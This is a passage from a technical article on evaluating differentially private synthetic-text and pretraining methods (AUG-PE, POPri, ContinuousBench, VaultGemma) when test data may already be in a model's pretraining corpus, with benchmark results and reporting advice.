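where "clip" cuts the difference off at −C and C. Replacing one note with an empty text can shift this average by at most C/B, and the random sampling hides a shift that small.

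Earlier methods clipped the whole logit, most of which reflects ordinary grammar and vocabulary. The differences vary about ten times less, so a clipping limit of about 1 can replace one of about 8. The method therefore needs far fewer notes per token and cuts computation by a factor of eight or more at the same privacy and quality.

The logit computed without a note, φ₀, doesn't count towards the privacy loss, which is reasonable only if the model hasn't already trained on the notes. A model that had memorised a note could reproduce it through φ₀ at any ε. Restricted data is therefore a much better test of the method than public reviews would be.

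An access agreement makes it unlikely that private notes entered the pretraining data, but can't rule it out. Someone may have posted notes by mistake or quoted them in a paper, and outsiders can't search most training corpora. The model will also have learned from other medical writing. The researchers tuned their sampling settings on imitation notes that the model wrote with no private note in the prompt.

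### Text newer than the model

A simpler check is to compare the dates of the private texts with those of the model's training data. AUG-PE, a method from Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), needs no training. A language model writes candidate texts, and the method counts how many private texts are closest to each candidate. It adds noise to the counts, keeps the candidates with the highest totals, has the model reword them, and repeats the process. The researchers tested it on Yelp reviews, peer reviews from a machine-learning conference, and medical abstracts published between 1 and 7 August 2023. Other researchers had collected the abstracts because they were newer than Llama 2's training data.

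Text that is too recent to be in one model's training data may be in a later model's. Xie and colleagues also used Mixtral, which was released in December 2023 and could have been trained on the abstracts. It did worse on them than the older GPT-3.5, so there is no sign that any such training helped.

Tan and colleagues used the same abstracts to test CTCL, their small generator, whose main training corpus dates from June 2023. They compared it with several other methods, including AUG-PE. These are the lowest and highest accuracies at ε = 1:

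| Task | Lowest | Highest | CTCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the stars of Yelp reviews | 66.8% | 68.2% | 67.7% |
| Predicting the next word of medical abstracts | 24.5% | 36.8% | 34.5% |
| Predicting the scores in peer reviews | 25.7% | 46.2% | 46.2% |

On Yelp, the methods all perform about the same. The other two tasks separate good methods from bad ones, but this may be because they are harder rather than because the text is newer. The dates also don't guarantee that the text was absent from pretraining, since some of the abstracts had probably appeared months earlier as preprints.

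New text can also contain old facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-J, an open model trained on The Pile, which has no text from after 2020. They collected 231 Wikipedia articles on science and 124 on AI, all created after that date. They had the model write an article from each title and used a program to check its claims against the real article.

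Before any fine-tuning, 52.1% of GPT-J's claims about the science topics were correct, although the articles were not in its pretraining data. For the AI topics, many of which didn't exist before 2020, 32.9% were correct. Fine-tuning on the articles without DP raised these figures to 56.1% and 37.7%, while fine-tuning with DP at ε = 8 gave 53.5% and 31.6%. Someone who saw only the 53.5% might attribute it to private training, although GPT-J was nearly as accurate before fine-tuning. A new review of a 1994 film is a weak test for the same reason, because the pretraining data may already include information about the film.

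In *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test collection of 134,000 speeches and debates from the legislatures of the United States, Britain and Canada, and 57,000 abstracts of biology preprints. They sort the texts by date and add more every six months, so researchers can select those written after a model's training data ends. For their own experiments with Llama 3 8B, whose training data ends in March 2023, they used texts from April 2023 to August 2024.

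POPri is a method for learning from text that must stay on people's phones. A model on a server writes ten texts for each of many prompts. The phones score how closely these resemble the texts they store, and add noise to the scores. The server then trains the model to prefer the best-scoring text for each prompt over the fifth-best, and repeats the process. Finally, it uses the model's output to train a second model small enough to run on a phone.

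At ε = 1, the small model predicted 68.6% of next tokens in the biology abstracts, compared with 60.6% before training and 72.2% after non-private training on the real abstracts. On the speeches it predicted 71.3%, compared with 68.4% before training and 74.5% after non-private training. The main comparison doesn't include a small model trained on Llama's text without feedback from phones, so some of the gain may have come from Llama rather than the private data. Hou and colleagues also treat every speech as coming from a different person, so ε = 1 overstates the protection for a politician who gave many speeches.

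### A new test every quarter

*ContinuousBench* (June 2026) avoids the problem of ageing data by replacing its test every quarter. Each release has a new collection of texts and a set of questions that a model should be unable to answer without those texts. Researchers make private synthetic text from the collection, and a standard program trains a model on the synthetic text and tests it on the questions. The same model must write the synthetic text and answer the questions, so a stronger model can't pass its own knowledge to a weaker one.

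The News collection consists of articles published after the model's training data ends. The Geminon collection describes 600 invented creatures modelled on Pokémon, with new names and statistics, in texts such as encyclopaedia entries and field journals. Since differential privacy is meant to suppress anything that depends on a single record, the main questions are about facts that many records repeat. Each of these facts occurs in about 200 Geminon texts or at least 200 news articles. The researchers counted a news article if adding it to a model's prompt led the model to the right answer.

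They tested two sizes of Gemma 3, an open Google model, on about 200,000 texts from each collection. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| What the model trained on | Geminon, 1 billion parameters | Geminon, 4 billion | News, 1 billion | News, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1.0 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 14.1 |
| DP synthetic text, ε = 10 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 14.5 | 19.6 |
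| DP synthetic text, ε = 100 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 25.9 |
| Synthetic text without DP | 86.3 | 92.5 | 53.0 | 65.5 |
| The real texts | 88.2 | 96.4 | 51.3 | 70.4 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. The figures in the main text differ for some of the DP runs, but they are also far below the non-private scores.

The models learned nearly as much from synthetic text generated without DP as from the real texts. With DP, nearly all of the Geminon facts disappeared, even at ε = 100, which is a very weak guarantee. But at that setting, the larger model learned about a fifth as much from the private synthetic news as from the real articles.

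Most of the loss occurs before the synthetic text is written. When the researchers skipped that step and trained the larger model with DP on the real texts, it still answered only 4.3% of the Geminon questions and 27.5% of the News questions at ε = 100. They suspect gradient clipping, because an unfamiliar name produces a large gradient, which DP training shrinks. The model may therefore learn a collection's style much better than its facts. They haven't tested this explanation, but the synthetic text is consistent with it. The larger model's private text at ε = 10 scored 0.73 for similarity to the real Geminon collection, compared with 0.87 between two halves of that collection, but it conveyed almost none of the facts.

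AUG-PE did no better than no training, scoring 0.2% on Geminon and 9.2% on News with the smaller model. It can only choose among texts the model can already write, and the model had no information about the Geminon creatures. Restaurant reviews are a much easier case, so AUG-PE's good results on Yelp may depend heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

Repetition made a large difference. In News, training on private synthetic text began to clearly outperform no training at about 600 articles per fact. On the 54 questions with at least 800 supporting articles, the larger model scored 63% at ε = 100 and 41% at ε = 10, compared with 17% without training. These figures are rough because there were so few questions.

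To check privacy, the researchers also asked about Geminon facts that occur in only one text. The larger model answered 0.8% of these questions correctly after training on differentially private (DP) synthetic text, but only 5.0% after training on the real texts. DP therefore had little to suppress, so the low score is weak evidence of protection.

The benchmark measures whether a model learns new facts, but private data has other uses. A company that wants better typing suggestions may care more about style, which DP preserved fairly well. DP also generally reduces accuracy less when there is more data, so the larger versions of both collections might give better results.

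### Pretraining with differential privacy

Keeping the test data out of pretraining does not protect people like Peter W., whose text is in the pretraining corpus. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that offers them some protection. Google pretrained it with DP from the start, on the same 13-trillion-token mixture as Gemma 2. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

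The privacy guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long article may fill several sequences, while several short reviews may share one. Repeated sequences count separately, and the developers' sampling could include the same document up to seven times. By the standard formula for groups of records, a text in seven sequences has an ε of 14 and a δ of about 0.00002. For a text in 13 or more sequences, as could happen with a widely copied IMDB review, δ exceeds 1 and the formula gives no guarantee, though a more precise calculation might.

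To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its output with the next 50. They counted exact matches and outputs within 10% of the original. They found neither for VaultGemma, while every earlier Gemma model they tested reproduced some text. For text that isn't repeated, the proof also limits leaks that such a test would miss.

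VaultGemma is also much weaker than its contemporaries, which might partly explain why it reproduced nothing. Its weakness can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 is about as capable and did memorise Peter W.'s phone number.

Training with DP makes the model much less accurate. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size and 6.0% for GPT-2. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 39.1%, below both Gemma 3 (61.0%) and GPT-2 (47.9%). Sinha and colleagues judge it about as useful overall as non-private models from five years earlier. Gemma 3 is from a later generation than VaultGemma, so DP may not account for the whole gap between them.

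Ramesh and colleagues make a closer comparison with a Gemma 2 model that had the same training mixture as VaultGemma but twice the parameters. When the models wrote about the newer science topics, 50.3% of the Gemma 2 model's claims were correct, compared with 39.5% of VaultGemma's and 39.1% of GPT-2's. GPT-2 came out before the articles on those topics existed, while VaultGemma had probably trained on them, so VaultGemma apparently gained almost nothing from that training.

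In September 2026, Ramesh and colleagues were still using VaultGemma as their example of a DP-pretrained model. VaultGemma isn't yet a practical replacement for ordinary models, but it is useful for experiments on reviews. If a researcher fine-tunes it on IMDB with DP, each stage has an ε, and composition gives a finite bound on the privacy loss for a review used in both.

### Using IMDB or Yelp anyway

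Researchers will keep using the review datasets, at least to compare their results with older ones. They can start by choosing models with searchable training corpora and published lists of tuning datasets. They can then check both for the review datasets, for every model in the experiment, including the classifier and the attacker. They should report how many private and test reviews they searched for, how long a match had to be and how they handled formatting.

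Accuracy figures should be compared with the reference runs that *ContinuousBench* requires: no training, training on the real data, and training on synthetic data made without DP. On 5,000 IMDB test reviews, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 94.2% with no training and 97.0% after training on real reviews. After training on synthetic reviews, it scored 95.9% when they were made with DP at ε = 10 and 96.4% when they were made without it, a difference of 22 test reviews.

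The untrained model's score also depends on the prompt. The 1-billion-parameter version averaged 77.0% with one prompt and three examples, but 89.7% with a better prompt and no examples. A researcher who used the first figure as the baseline could credit private training with almost 13 points that came from changing the prompt.

A task with more room for improvement would be more useful than reporting sentiment accuracy to another decimal place. Yelp could provide one, with questions about businesses that opened after the model's release, such as what a restaurant is known for. Each business would need hundreds of reviews, because otherwise the test would ask for details that DP is supposed to hide. The 2011 IMDB set is unsuitable because it has too few reviews of each film, and web training data already contains a lot about many of the films.

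Researchers who add a comparison with newer reviews should report those results separately. They should give the dates of the new reviews and the exact version of each model, since later models may train on those reviews too.

The privacy claim should cover only what the method protects. Hou and colleagues state that they make no claim about the data used to pretrain their language models. A paper on IMDB could similarly state: "Fine-tuning satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 for each review in the private set. The base model may have trained on the same reviews, and this guarantee does not limit what the base model reveals about those reviews."
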